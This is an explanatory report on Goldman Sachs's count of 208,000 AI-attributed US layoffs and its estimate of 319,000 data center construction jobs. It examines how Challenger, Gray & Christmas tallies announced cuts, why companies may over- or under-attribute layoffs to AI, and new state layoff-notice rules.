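# Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI and 319,000 data center construction jobs

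## The two figures and where they come from

On Tuesday, December 1, 2026, the investment bank Goldman Sachs published two figures on artificial intelligence (AI) and employment in the United States. They appeared in the AI Adoption Tracker, its recurring research note on business use of AI, investment in AI and AI's effect on jobs. Goldman economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. They also estimated that the branches of construction that do data center work, such as electrical and cooling contractors, had gained 319,000 jobs since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction employment. Data centers house the computers that run AI.

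Three days later, Fortune put the two numbers into one headline, joined by the word "versus". In the article, *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Nick Lichtenberg warned that the numbers "aren't apples to apples". The layoff count includes only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI. The construction figure is an estimate of how far employment has risen above its normal trend, and those jobs end when the building is done. Lichtenberg still interpreted the gap, arguing that AI's biggest measurable effect on hiring so far comes from the hardware, and that AI looks for now more like a boom in capital spending than a revolution in productivity. The gap can support that reading only if the two numbers can sensibly be compared.

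Other outlets repeated the pairing within a day. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) set the layoffs "against" the construction jobs in its title. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *高盛AI报告：裁员20万背后 数据中心建设增32万岗位* (2026), kept the caveat that the two numbers use different definitions, but wrongly said that both changes had happened over the same period. The layoff count starts in May 2023, while the construction estimate starts in 2022.

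### The AI Adoption Tracker

According to Goldman Sachs, Briggs co-leads the global economics team in its research division, and Dong is an economist there. The division writes mainly for the bank's clients, most of whom are investors, and the wider public knows the December figures through the press. Fortune published the fullest account. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, draws on a separate report by Yahoo Finance, whose journalists had seen Dong's analysis. The article gives the same total of 208,000 layoffs and adds that only about 1,200 of them came in October.

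Goldman has published the tracker since at least late 2024, when it compared one quarter with the next. Its economists then estimated that 6.1% of American businesses used AI, up from 5.9% a quarter earlier, as PYMNTS reported in *Goldman Sachs*. The edition for the second quarter of 2025 also compared quarters. The tracker seems to have come out more often in 2026, including in March, at the end of May and at the start of December.

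Each edition presents outside data alongside Goldman's own estimates. The economists use a Census Bureau survey to track adoption. To track investment, they have used stock analysts' forecasts of semiconductor revenue, the US national accounts and shipments of AI hardware from Taiwan. MacroBusiness' *AI producivity boom commences* (2026) includes an extract from a spring edition that shows all three. For jobs, they follow AI-attributed layoffs, construction employment, unemployment among young technology workers and the share of large companies that mention AI and labor together on their earnings calls. The December edition put worldwide AI-related corporate investment at more than $1 trillion for 2026, and AI hardware investment in the US national accounts at $697 billion, or 2.1% of GDP, above its 2022 level.

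In mid-2025, Goldman's economists saw no significant effect of AI on most labor market outcomes and no recent layoff announcements that explicitly cited AI, according to Lichtenberg's *How much is AI really replacing jobs?* (2025). By the end of May 2026, they had counted 136,000 AI-attributed layoffs and put the construction gain at 212,000 jobs, according to Lichtenberg's *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (2026). More than a third of the December layoff total, 72,000, was therefore added in the six months before the December edition. Dong wrote in that edition that AI's effect on the labor market had become "increasingly visible in recent months". She and Briggs saw employment suffering in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Across industries outside manufacturing, they reported a statistically significant link between more businesses using AI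 and weaker payroll growth.

### How many businesses use AI

In the December tracker, 25.0% of US establishments used AI, up 0.4 percentage points from the previous reading, and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60%. Companies have lately underestimated their future use of AI. At the end of May, 22.7% expected to be using it six months later, 2.3 points below the December figure. In 2023 they overestimated its growth, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed. Businesses in the third quarter of that year expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%.

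These percentages come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The bureau splits its sample of about 1.2 million businesses (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026) into six panels of roughly 200,000, and each business answers once every twelve weeks for a year. Goldman refers to "establishments", which usually means single workplaces, but a Federal Reserve (2026) comparison of three surveys of AI use describes the Census survey as firm-level.

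The series has a break because the bureau changed its question. Until the autumn of 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". From November 17, 2025 it asked about use in any business function. A bakery whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot would have answered no to the old question and could answer yes to the new one. The measured share jumped from about 10% to about 18%, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, and most of that jump must come from the wording. The bureau did not run the two questions at the same time, so there is no overlap that a statistician could use to link the results. A federal shutdown had halted collection from October 1 through November 13, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. The 25.0% for December 2026 is therefore not directly comparable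 with the 9.2% that Goldman gave for mid-2025.

The national rate has grown under the new wording. It ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and was near 25% by the autumn. A smaller complication is that on October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term used to be artificial intelligence (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The last survey round before the change gave 24.6% for all businesses, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Goldman's 25.0% probably comes from a later round, which would mean the name changed during the 0.4-point rise.

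The quarter of businesses that use AI also employ more than a quarter of workers, because large firms use AI more than small ones. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The share is higher still when measured by spending, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product or service as of September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). None of these measures captures how much work AI does in a firm. In the Census figure, a company that used AI once in two weeks for one task counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around it.

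### Layoffs, jobs and what would have happened anyway

Goldman's 208,000 covers only layoffs, which differ from lost jobs. In a layoff, an employer ends a worker's employment for business reasons. A job is a position on a payroll, and it can disappear without a layoff. If a customer service team of ten starts using AI, two members retire, and the company doesn't replace them, the team loses two jobs without a layoff. A company can also lay off two people and hire two others with different skills, which leaves the number of jobs unchanged. Lichtenberg lists some of what the figure leaves out, including hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

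Economists also distinguish gross job losses, which are all the losses added up, from the net change, which is what remains after gains offset losses. The best-known US employment figure, the monthly change in payroll employment from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), is net. In November 2026 it was minus 6,000, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Specialty contractors on nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs that month, so the rest of the economy lost about 14,800 on net. The count of AI-attributed layoffs is gross, because Goldman deducts nothing for people who found other work or for hiring elsewhere in the same company.

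Goldman also estimates AI's "net drag", the number of jobs a month that AI subtracts from employment growth after some gains are counted. In late May 2026 the estimate was about 11,000, down from about 16,000 two months earlier. In the June article, Lichtenberg attributed the drop mainly to data center construction. Construction hiring can therefore lower the estimate even if office workers are faring no better.

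The two December figures also differ in that the first is a running total and the second is a gap between two job counts. The 208,000 adds up layoffs over 42 months, so it still includes someone who was laid off in June 2023 and found a better job that August. Apart from corrections, it can only rise. The 319,000 is the number of jobs in data-center-exposed construction now, minus the number there would be if those trades had followed the broader trend. It can fall, and it will if contractors finish their projects and do not start as many new ones.

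At the end of May, Goldman's estimate of data center construction jobs was 212,000, growing by roughly 9,000 a month. Six months at that pace would have added 54,000 jobs. The December estimate was 319,000, an increase of 107,000, about twice as much, so either hiring sped up sharply or Goldman revised its estimates for earlier months.

Announced job cuts also differ from changes in payroll employment because an announcement only states what a company intends to do. The company may spread the cuts over a year, scale them back, or meet part of them by leaving vacancies unfilled. Payroll employment is the BLS's monthly estimate of how many jobs exist, based on a survey of employers and revised as more responses arrive. When the bureau published the November figures, it also lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs, more than three times Goldman's estimated net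 drag over two months. A drag that small is hard to see in the national total, even if it is real.

Any claim about AI's effect is a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI. If a company whose sales are falling lays off 500 people and names AI as the reason, the effect of AI is 500 minus the number it would have laid off anyway, which nobody observes. Goldman makes no such subtraction for the 208,000, since it uses the reason each company gave. It does compare the 319,000 with the broader trend in construction, so that figure's accuracy depends on how well the trend predicts what these contractors would otherwise have done.

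### The size of the labor market

American employers have roughly 160 million jobs on their payrolls. The 319,000 construction jobs amount to about one in every 500.

The usual measure of layoffs is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the BLS asks employers each month how many people they hired, how many quit and how many they laid off or discharged. In an ordinary month of the mid-2020s, employers laid off or discharged around 1.7 million people. Goldman's count averages just under 5,000 AI-attributed layoffs a month, or about three in every thousand layoffs. The full 208,000 equals less than four days of ordinary layoffs. Even in April 2026, the highest month Goldman had recorded at that time, its count of 21,900 was little more than 1% of a normal month's layoffs. The comparison is rough because JOLTS covers layoffs that have taken place and Goldman's count is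 based on company announcements, but no plausible correction would change the order of magnitude.

Employment can hold steady despite layoffs on this scale because hiring is on the same scale. The US economy creates and destroys 25 to 35 million jobs a year, according to the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources. Briggs expects AI to eventually displace about 9% of workers, which he equated with 15 million people in remarks quoted by the Miami Herald. The 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023 are about 1.4% of that number.

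The losses that Dong and Briggs describe fall on a few office occupations, and the construction gains go to a few building trades. Changes that are small nationally can therefore be large within an occupation, so a graphic designer or an electrician may see a very different labor market than the national totals suggest.

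## How layoffs attributed to AI are counted

An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut that an employer has announced and blamed on AI. The count therefore includes cuts that are only planned, and leaves out workers whom employers replace with software without saying so. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can't supply the figure because its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey asks employers how many people they laid off but not why. The usual source is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Challenger has yearly totals of announced US job cuts going back to 1989 and publishes new figures every month by industry, state and reason.

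### How a cut enters the Challenger count

Challenger's researchers look for job cuts in public statements and government filings, HR Dive reported in mid-2025. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator, describes the source as mass layoff data from state labor departments. States have this data because US law requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. Dell accounted for much of the technology total in March 2026, and Challenger took Dell's number from the company's latest annual filing, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Leads All Reasons For U.S. Job Cuts In March, Report Says* (2026). An annual filing covers a year that has already ended, so a monthly figure can include people who left long before.

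Challenger uses the employer's announced figure for the size of a cut, even if the employer gave a range or plans to spread the cut over several years, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) notes that some cuts consist of workers who will choose to leave through early retirement or similar offers. "Job cut" is therefore a more accurate term for what the firm counts than "layoff", the word Goldman and most newspapers use.

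Challenger then assigns a reason to each cut. The July 2026 report lists 25 reasons, from bankruptcy to avian flu. The monthly figures for these reasons add up to exactly 33,429, the total for all cuts announced that month, so the firm counts each job under only one reason. It records the reason the employer gives and does not investigate whether it is true, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out.

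Challenger added AI to its list of reasons for job cuts in 2023 and recorded the first cuts under it, about 3,900, that May. It kept its existing category, "technological update", for cuts that follow from new technology in general. In the first half of 2025 it recorded about 20,000 cuts under that category and only 75 under AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected that some of the 20,000 were due to AI, and thought that some companies avoided the term because they "don't want press on it".

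By the end of 2025, the older category was called "Technological Update (possibly AI)" and included 20,219 cuts for the year. In 2026 Challenger used two versions of this category. Through July, the one marked "automation" had 1,353 cuts and the one marked "possibly AI" had 12. The firm uses "possibly AI" when a company gives new technology as its main reason and alludes to AI without tying it directly to the cuts.

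Andy Challenger said in July that naming AI as a reason for layoffs can please investors but put off current and future employees, and that companies had gone from hedging to citing it aggressively. This change in wording must explain part of the growth in the AI category. The category totaled 142,393 cuts in 2026 through November, 2.6 times as many as in all of 2025. With the "possibly AI" cuts added to both years, the 2026 total is only 1.9 times the 2025 total.

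In July 2026, Visa announced that it would cut 7% of its staff in an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger counted those cuts under AI. The same month, Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions after it adopted software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, and hospital leaders called that description misleading. Datavant advertises AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger classified the cuts as "possibly AI". Those 12 positions were the only cuts in that category in the first seven months of 2026.

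A company can also cite AI as a reason for layoffs without meaning that AI will do the work of the people it lays off. Cisco said in May that it would cut nearly 4,000 jobs in a restructuring to focus more on AI and other growth areas, according to HR Dive (2026). Such a company may be moving money from payroll to AI products or equipment. Andy Challenger seemed to describe both situations in March, when he said that companies were shifting budgets toward AI at the expense of jobs, and that actual replacement was visible in technology companies, where AI can take over coding.

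### The monthly figures

Very few layoffs were attributed to AI in the first two years, and they have come in bursts since. The table gives Challenger's figures, along with figures for 2023, for January and February 2026, and for August and September 2026 that were calculated from them by subtraction. The 2024 figure comes from Eastern Mirror (2026).

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share | AI total since 2023 |
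|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,247 | 721,677 | 0.6% | 4,247 |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 761,358 | 1.7% | 16,989 |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% | 71,825 |
| January–February 2026 | 12,304 | 156,742 | 8% | 84,129 |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% | 99,470 |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% | 120,960 |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% | 159,539 |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% | 173,568 |
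| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% | 184,538 |
| August–September 2026 | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% | 191,961 |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% | 193,226 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% | 214,218 |

Employers attributed 31,039 job cuts to AI in October 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report October 2025*, 2025), more than half of that year's total. They attributed 6,280 to it in November and 142 in December. AI was the reason employers gave most often from March through July 2026. In August it dropped to fourth place with 3,462 cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026).

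Four months (October 2025 and April, May and November 2026) account for 52% of all AI-attributed cuts since 2023. With numbers this uneven, a few large employers can make a month look like a surge or a lull, so a single month is weak evidence of the trend.

On December 4, Lichtenberg wrote in Fortune that the layoff count "has gone flat". That was a fair description of the data through October, the latest month in the article. October's 1,265 cuts were the lowest monthly figure of the year, and the running total had grown by fewer than 9,000 in three months. But Challenger had published its November report the day before, and AI-attributed cuts were back up to 20,992, more than 16 times the October number. The November AI figures come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). They fit Challenger's own earlier reports exactly, since the firm's total at the end of 2025 plus the 142,393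 cuts for 2026 gives 214,218. Goldman's 208,000 also omits the rebound because it stops at October.

Announced job cuts rose by 31,327 from October to November, and cuts attributed to AI made up 19,727 of that increase. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger as saying that AI "was back in a big way". He said the difference was that insurers and makers of consumer products were citing it as well as technology companies. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) also focused on the spread beyond technology.

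The industry totals support this. In May, technology companies announced 38,242 cuts for all reasons, almost as many as employers across the whole economy attributed to AI. In November they announced only 6,949, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Even if all of those were attributed to AI, about 14,000 other AI-attributed cuts came from outside technology. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, the most in any month since at least 2012, and insurers announced 5,711, the most on record.

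### How Goldman's total compares

Faisal (2026) noted in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, on the technology news site Paktechstan, that Goldman has not shown how it arrives at its 208,000. Fortune (2025) described a Goldman layoff tracker and an analysis by the bank's economist Ronnie Walker of what nearly all companies in the S&P 500 stock index had said about their third quarter. Walker found that the companies attributed only a minority of the layoffs they discussed to AI, though the share had risen notably during 2025. Goldman could have based its count on such material, Challenger's reports, or both.

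Goldman's earlier total of 136,000 layoffs attributed to AI runs through April 2026, according to Puresource News. Goldman counted about 21,900 for that month, close to Challenger's figure of 21,490, which CME Group (2026) also reported.

| | Total through April 2026 | Total through October 2026 | Added from May to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman | 136,000 | 208,000 | 72,000 |
| Challenger | 120,960 | 193,226 | 72,266 |
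| Difference | about 15,000 | about 14,800 | almost none |

Goldman almost certainly takes most of its numbers from Challenger. Two teams that independently searched for announcements and decided which ones to blame on AI would be very unlikely to agree this closely over six months in which the monthly number fell from 38,579 to 1,265. Goldman's figure for October, about 1,200, is also close to Challenger's 1,265, and Goldman's total starts in May 2023, the month Challenger first recorded AI as a reason for layoffs.

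The remaining gap of about 15,000 between Goldman's and Challenger's totals had opened by the end of April 2026, probably before 2026 began, and has not grown since April. A likely source is the "possibly AI" category, which held 20,219 cuts in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. Adding that category would explain the gap's timing, but the full category is about 5,000 cuts too large. Allowing for rounding in Goldman's totals, the gap is between about 14,500 and 15,300. Goldman may have included only the cuts in the category that looked most like AI. It may also have added announcements from its own tracker that Challenger had filed under restructuring or cost-cutting. Neither Goldman nor Challenger has published enough to confirm the explanation.

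The gap between Goldman's 208,000 and the 193,000 counted by Challenger, an outplacement firm, is only 7% of Goldman's total, so it hardly affects the scale of the figure. Goldman's figure is probably Challenger's count with something added, which matters more because neither would then independently confirm the other. Any weakness in how Challenger sorts announcements would also affect Goldman's figure.

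### Cases that strain the definition

Procter & Gamble, the Ohio company that makes Tide and Pampers, said in November 2026 that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CFi.CN says it will do this through automation. The plan probably accounts for much of the November rebound. Technology companies and insurers together announced 12,660 cuts that month, so even if all of these were attributed to AI, more than 8,000 AI cuts must have come from other industries. Consumer products makers are the other group that Andy Challenger named. Ohio led all states with 15,790 announced cuts, up from 1,380 in November 2025, and Procter & Gamble is by far the most likely explanation for such a large jump in its home state. If nearly all the Ohio cuts are the company's and Challenger attributed them to AI, the plan accounts for up to three quarters of the national AI figure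 for the month.

This plan raises almost every difficulty in the definition. The company gave a range of 20% to 30%, which Challenger has to turn into a single number. For a division of 10,000 people, that would mean 2,000 to 3,000 jobs, and Challenger does not explain in its note on ranges which end it uses. It counts all of the cuts in November 2026, although the company has until 2030 to carry out the plan. It is also uncertain whether AI is the reason for the cuts. A packing line that runs without operators may involve little or no AI, and Challenger has a separate category for automation. If Challenger had used that category, the AI total for November might have been as low as 5,000, and the rebound would have been much less newsworthy.

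A company may also announce a cut and never make it. Challenger's figures show no sign that the firm later removes such cuts. From March through August 2026, its AI total for the year grew each month by exactly the number of new cuts. HR Dive mentions that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, slowed its AI-driven job cuts after concluding that they had gone too far. If a US company similarly abandoned half of an announced cut, the count would not change.

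Many of the employers in the count have staff around the world. Challenger says it tracks job cuts by "U.S.-based employers", which specifies where the company is but not where the jobs are. It assigns cuts to the place of the layoff or to the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. When an American company announces one worldwide figure, as Procter & Gamble and Cisco did in percentages or round numbers, the US total may therefore include workers in Poland or India. This makes the total especially hard to compare with US payroll employment or construction jobs, which are all in the country. The count might also miss a foreign company's layoffs at an American site, although a state layoff notice would reveal them even if its headquarters made no announcement.

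Some announcements give several reasons for a cut. In May 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it would cut 14% of its workforce. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, attributed the decision partly to AI, writing to employees that engineers were now finishing in days what used to take a team weeks. Because Challenger never counts a job twice, it must either choose one reason for such a cut or divide the jobs between reasons, and companies rarely give it the information to divide them. Suppose a company cuts 1,000 jobs and blames falling revenue and AI equally. Challenger would count 1,000 AI layoffs if it filed the cut under AI and none if it filed it under economic conditions, and neither number would be a good estimate of what the company said.

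The total is too high as a count of US layoffs that employers blame on AI insofar as it includes plans that companies later abandon, jobs abroad, and layoffs with mixed reasons that are filed under AI. It is too low insofar as it leaves out layoffs with mixed reasons that are filed elsewhere and the "possibly AI" cuts of 2025. The November figure is probably too high overall, since so much of it seems to depend on a plan that runs to 2030.

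### AI's share of all announced cuts

US employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. They blamed AI for 142,393 of the cuts, or 21%. By October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the leading reason for the year, with 130,531 cuts. They were again the leading reason in November, with a third of that month's total. Employers have blamed AI for about 6% of all cuts announced since the start of 2023.

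The overall total fell so sharply mainly because the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, was the reason for 293,753 announced cuts in 2025, most of them among federal workers. Government employers announced about 284,000 fewer cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, which is 59% of the decline. Excluding government, the total still fell by 22%. Announced cuts in retail and warehousing each fell by 77%, while those in technology rose by 16%.

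AI's share of all announced cuts has therefore grown faster than the number of cuts attributed to AI. The number was 2.6 times as high as in the first eleven months of 2025, while the share rose from under 5% to 21%. If employers had announced as many cuts overall as they did the year before, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would have been 12% of the total.

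## Whether AI caused the layoffs blamed on it

Goldman and Challenger both rely on the reason the employer gives, and an employer that says it cut jobs "because of AI" can mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "because of AI"

Suppose a software company lays off 100 customer support workers and names AI as the reason. Taken literally, this means AI already does their work. A chatbot answers most of the questions customers used to send them, and their remaining colleagues can handle the rest. Salesforce, which sells business software, gave this kind of explanation in 2025, when its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI had helped the company cut about 4,000 customer service roles, according to eMarketer's *AI helped cut costs in 2025 but may hurt future leadership pipelines*.

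The company may instead expect AI to do the work later, and cut staff while the chatbot is still in testing. Accenture, a consulting firm, cited AI's potential to automate human work when it cut about 11,000 roles, eMarketer reports, and HP plans to lay off 4,000 to 6,000 people by 2028 as it reorganizes around AI. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Giella (2026) quotes Andy Challenger as saying that the employers behind November's cuts were tying AI and automation to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". These workers do lose their jobs, but if the forecast is wrong, the company may have to hire again.

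Another possibility is that the company is cutting jobs to help pay for chips, data centers and AI software. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, who said of the April 2026 figures that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". In that case, the boom in AI spending is causing the layoffs, even if AI can't do any of the support workers' tasks. Since some of that spending goes into data centers, a single decision to cut jobs to pay for AI can add to both of Goldman's figures.

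Finally, the layoffs may have nothing to do with AI. A company may cut jobs because sales are weak or because it hired too many people a few years earlier, then blame AI because that explanation is more flattering. Critics call this AI washing.

| What "because of AI" means | Has AI taken over the work? | Would the company have cut the jobs without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Yes | No |
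| The company expects AI to do the work | Not yet | No |
| The company needs the money for AI | Not necessarily | Probably not |
| AI washing | No | Yes |

Challenger counts all of these under AI if the employer names AI. A single layoff decision can also involve several of them. A company with weak sales may need to save money, choose to cut support staff because it hopes a chatbot can do their work, and then spend part of the savings on AI.

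### Amazon and Block

Amazon's executives explained the same layoffs in different ways within a few days. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. On October 28 the company announced 14,000 corporate job cuts, describing AI as the most transformative technology since the internet and arguing for a leaner organization. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs*, called the cuts the latest in a wave of AI-linked layoffs. But on October 30 Jassy told investors that they were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He attributed them to culture, meaning the layers of management Amazon had added as it grew.

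If Amazon's 14,000 are among the cuts that Challenger attributed to AI that month, they make up 45% of the month's figure and nearly 7% of Goldman's 208,000. In January 2026 Amazon cut another 16,000 corporate jobs, this time citing layers and bureaucracy. Challenger cannot have attributed all of those to AI, because its AI total for January and February combined was 12,304. The two rounds came three months apart and probably had much the same causes, but Challenger may have categorized them differently because of how Amazon worded the announcements.

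Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, said in February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that the business was strong and that AI tools allowed much smaller teams to do more. Block never withdrew that explanation, but skeptics pointed to its hiring record. The company had grown from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to nearly 13,000 four years later. Dorsey conceded that Block had overhired during the pandemic, but said it had corrected the mistake in 2024.

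Block's later results may not show whether AI caused its layoffs. If the company does as well with 6,000 people as it did with 10,000, that would be consistent with Dorsey's explanation, but also with Block never having needed the other 4,000. To tell which is true, an outsider would have to know what those people did and whether AI now does it, and companies don't publish that.

### The argument that the count is too high

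The consultancy Oxford Economics has suggested that some companies describe layoffs as AI-driven to give investors a more positive story than weak demand or past overhiring, according to Workplace Insight's *Evidence of AI-driven job losses remains limited, says Oxford Economics report*. Andy Challenger has also said that AI pleases investors and that companies now cite it aggressively. These statements are evidence of a motive for blaming AI, but they don't show how many companies have acted on it.

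The argument also depends on investors rewarding companies for citing AI, and the evidence for this is weaker. CBS News gives the example of Allbirds, a sneaker maker whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move from footwear to AI. Because Allbirds was changing its business, the rise is little evidence of how investors respond to layoffs. Block is a closer example, since its shares jumped more than 20% in after-hours trading on the day of its announcement. But Block published its quarterly results at the same time, and investors may have welcomed the lower costs whatever the reason for them.

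A proper test of whether investors reward companies for blaming layoffs on AI would look at companies that announced cuts of similar size. It would compare the share price changes of those that named AI with those of companies that gave other reasons, after subtracting the movement of the whole market. A few large jumps aren't enough evidence, because companies whose shares barely moved get little coverage. Even if investors don't reward AI washing, executives may do it because they believe investors will.

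Other causes could also explain many of the cuts. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers blamed economic conditions for more than four times as many job losses as AI, according to Workplace Insight. Tariffs also put pressure on companies. *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports Ronnie Walker's analysis of S&P 500 companies for the third quarter of 2025, which found that those that discussed tariffs most had cut their job openings disproportionately. Some planned to offset the cost of tariffs by hiring less, reducing headcount or investing in AI. Such a company could blame AI for a layoff that tariffs caused.

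Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do the same with AI, looking for a single cause of each layoff makes little sense. A company that lays off support staff after adopting a chatbot and losing sales might have kept them if sales had stayed good or if it had no chatbot. The chatbot and the weak sales both caused those layoffs, but a tally with one reason per job has to omit one of them.

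Skeptics also point to labor market data. Elena Magrini, an economist at the analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that despite claims of AI replacing workers en masse, "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Although this is good evidence against mass replacement, it is weak evidence against Goldman's count. The 208,000 layoffs equal only about 0.13% of US payroll employment, so even if AI replaced every one of those workers, Magrini would still see no mass replacement.

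### The argument that the count is too low

The count leaves out jobs that companies eliminate by not replacing people who leave. About 2% of American employees quit in an ordinary month, so a department with typical turnover that stops hiring shrinks by about a fifth in a year.

Walker's study of S&P 500 companies suggests that this is happening. Companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce cut job openings more sharply in 2025 than the others did. Companies attributed just over 15% of the layoffs they discussed that quarter to AI. Walker still found no relationship between AI exposure and labor market outcomes across the economy, and the pattern among companies doesn't prove that AI caused the cuts in openings. Companies under pressure to cut costs may hire less and also talk more about AI. Such talk has also become so common that it distinguishes companies less than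 it did. Lichtenberg reports that more than half of the information technology companies in the Russell 3000 stock index that reported results for the third quarter of 2026 mentioned AI and labor together on their earnings calls.

Danish payroll records support the same conclusion as the earnings calls. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found that employment at smaller firms that adopted AI fell below its previous path because they hired fewer people rather than laying workers off.

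Some layoffs caused by AI also go unannounced, or the employer gives another reason for them. Ed Yardeni, president of Yardeni Research, sees some evidence of AI-related job losses in official data. Layoffs in professional and business services, where many jobs are vulnerable to AI, were 150,000 higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to CBS News. Employers across all industries blamed AI for 15,341 cuts that month. The official data don't include reasons for layoffs, so the increase may have had nothing to do with AI, but it is large enough to include many layoffs caused by AI that employers never attributed to it.

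Some employers also avoid naming AI as a reason for layoffs. *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* gives the risk to their reputation as one possible explanation for the results of an experiment in that state.

### New York's layoff-notice question

New York requires businesses with 50 or more employees to notify the state of large layoffs. In March 2025, its Department of Labor added a checkbox to the form for employers to report that "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts. Employers that tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices over the following year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They gave reasons such as economic circumstances, lost contracts and relocation.

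Zero is surprisingly low, given that employers attributed 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. The same share of New York's notices would be about seven. The comparison is imperfect because a few very large employers account for most AI-attributed cuts, so the share of companies that name AI must be smaller than the share of jobs. But the form's wording covers any automation, which should have made employers more likely to tick the box.

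If employers told the state the truth, companies that blame AI in public may be exaggerating, which would make the 208,000 too high. If they left the box empty to avoid trouble, AI layoffs are going unreported, and the total may be too low. The National Law Review article gives two other explanations. The legislature never amended the underlying law, so employers may doubt whether they have to answer. The state also doesn't define automation or explain whether it must be the only cause of the layoffs or just one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox will mean little until there is clear guidance.

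Other states are adopting stronger rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a law on September 30 that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish a summary every quarter.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it at the end of August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Annual reports on hiring could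 reveal unfilled vacancies, which layoff notices don't show.

### What employers say in surveys

Survey answers usually stay confidential, so employers have less reason to shape them to impress investors or protect their reputations. The managers who answer know what they did, but they still have to guess what they would have done without AI.

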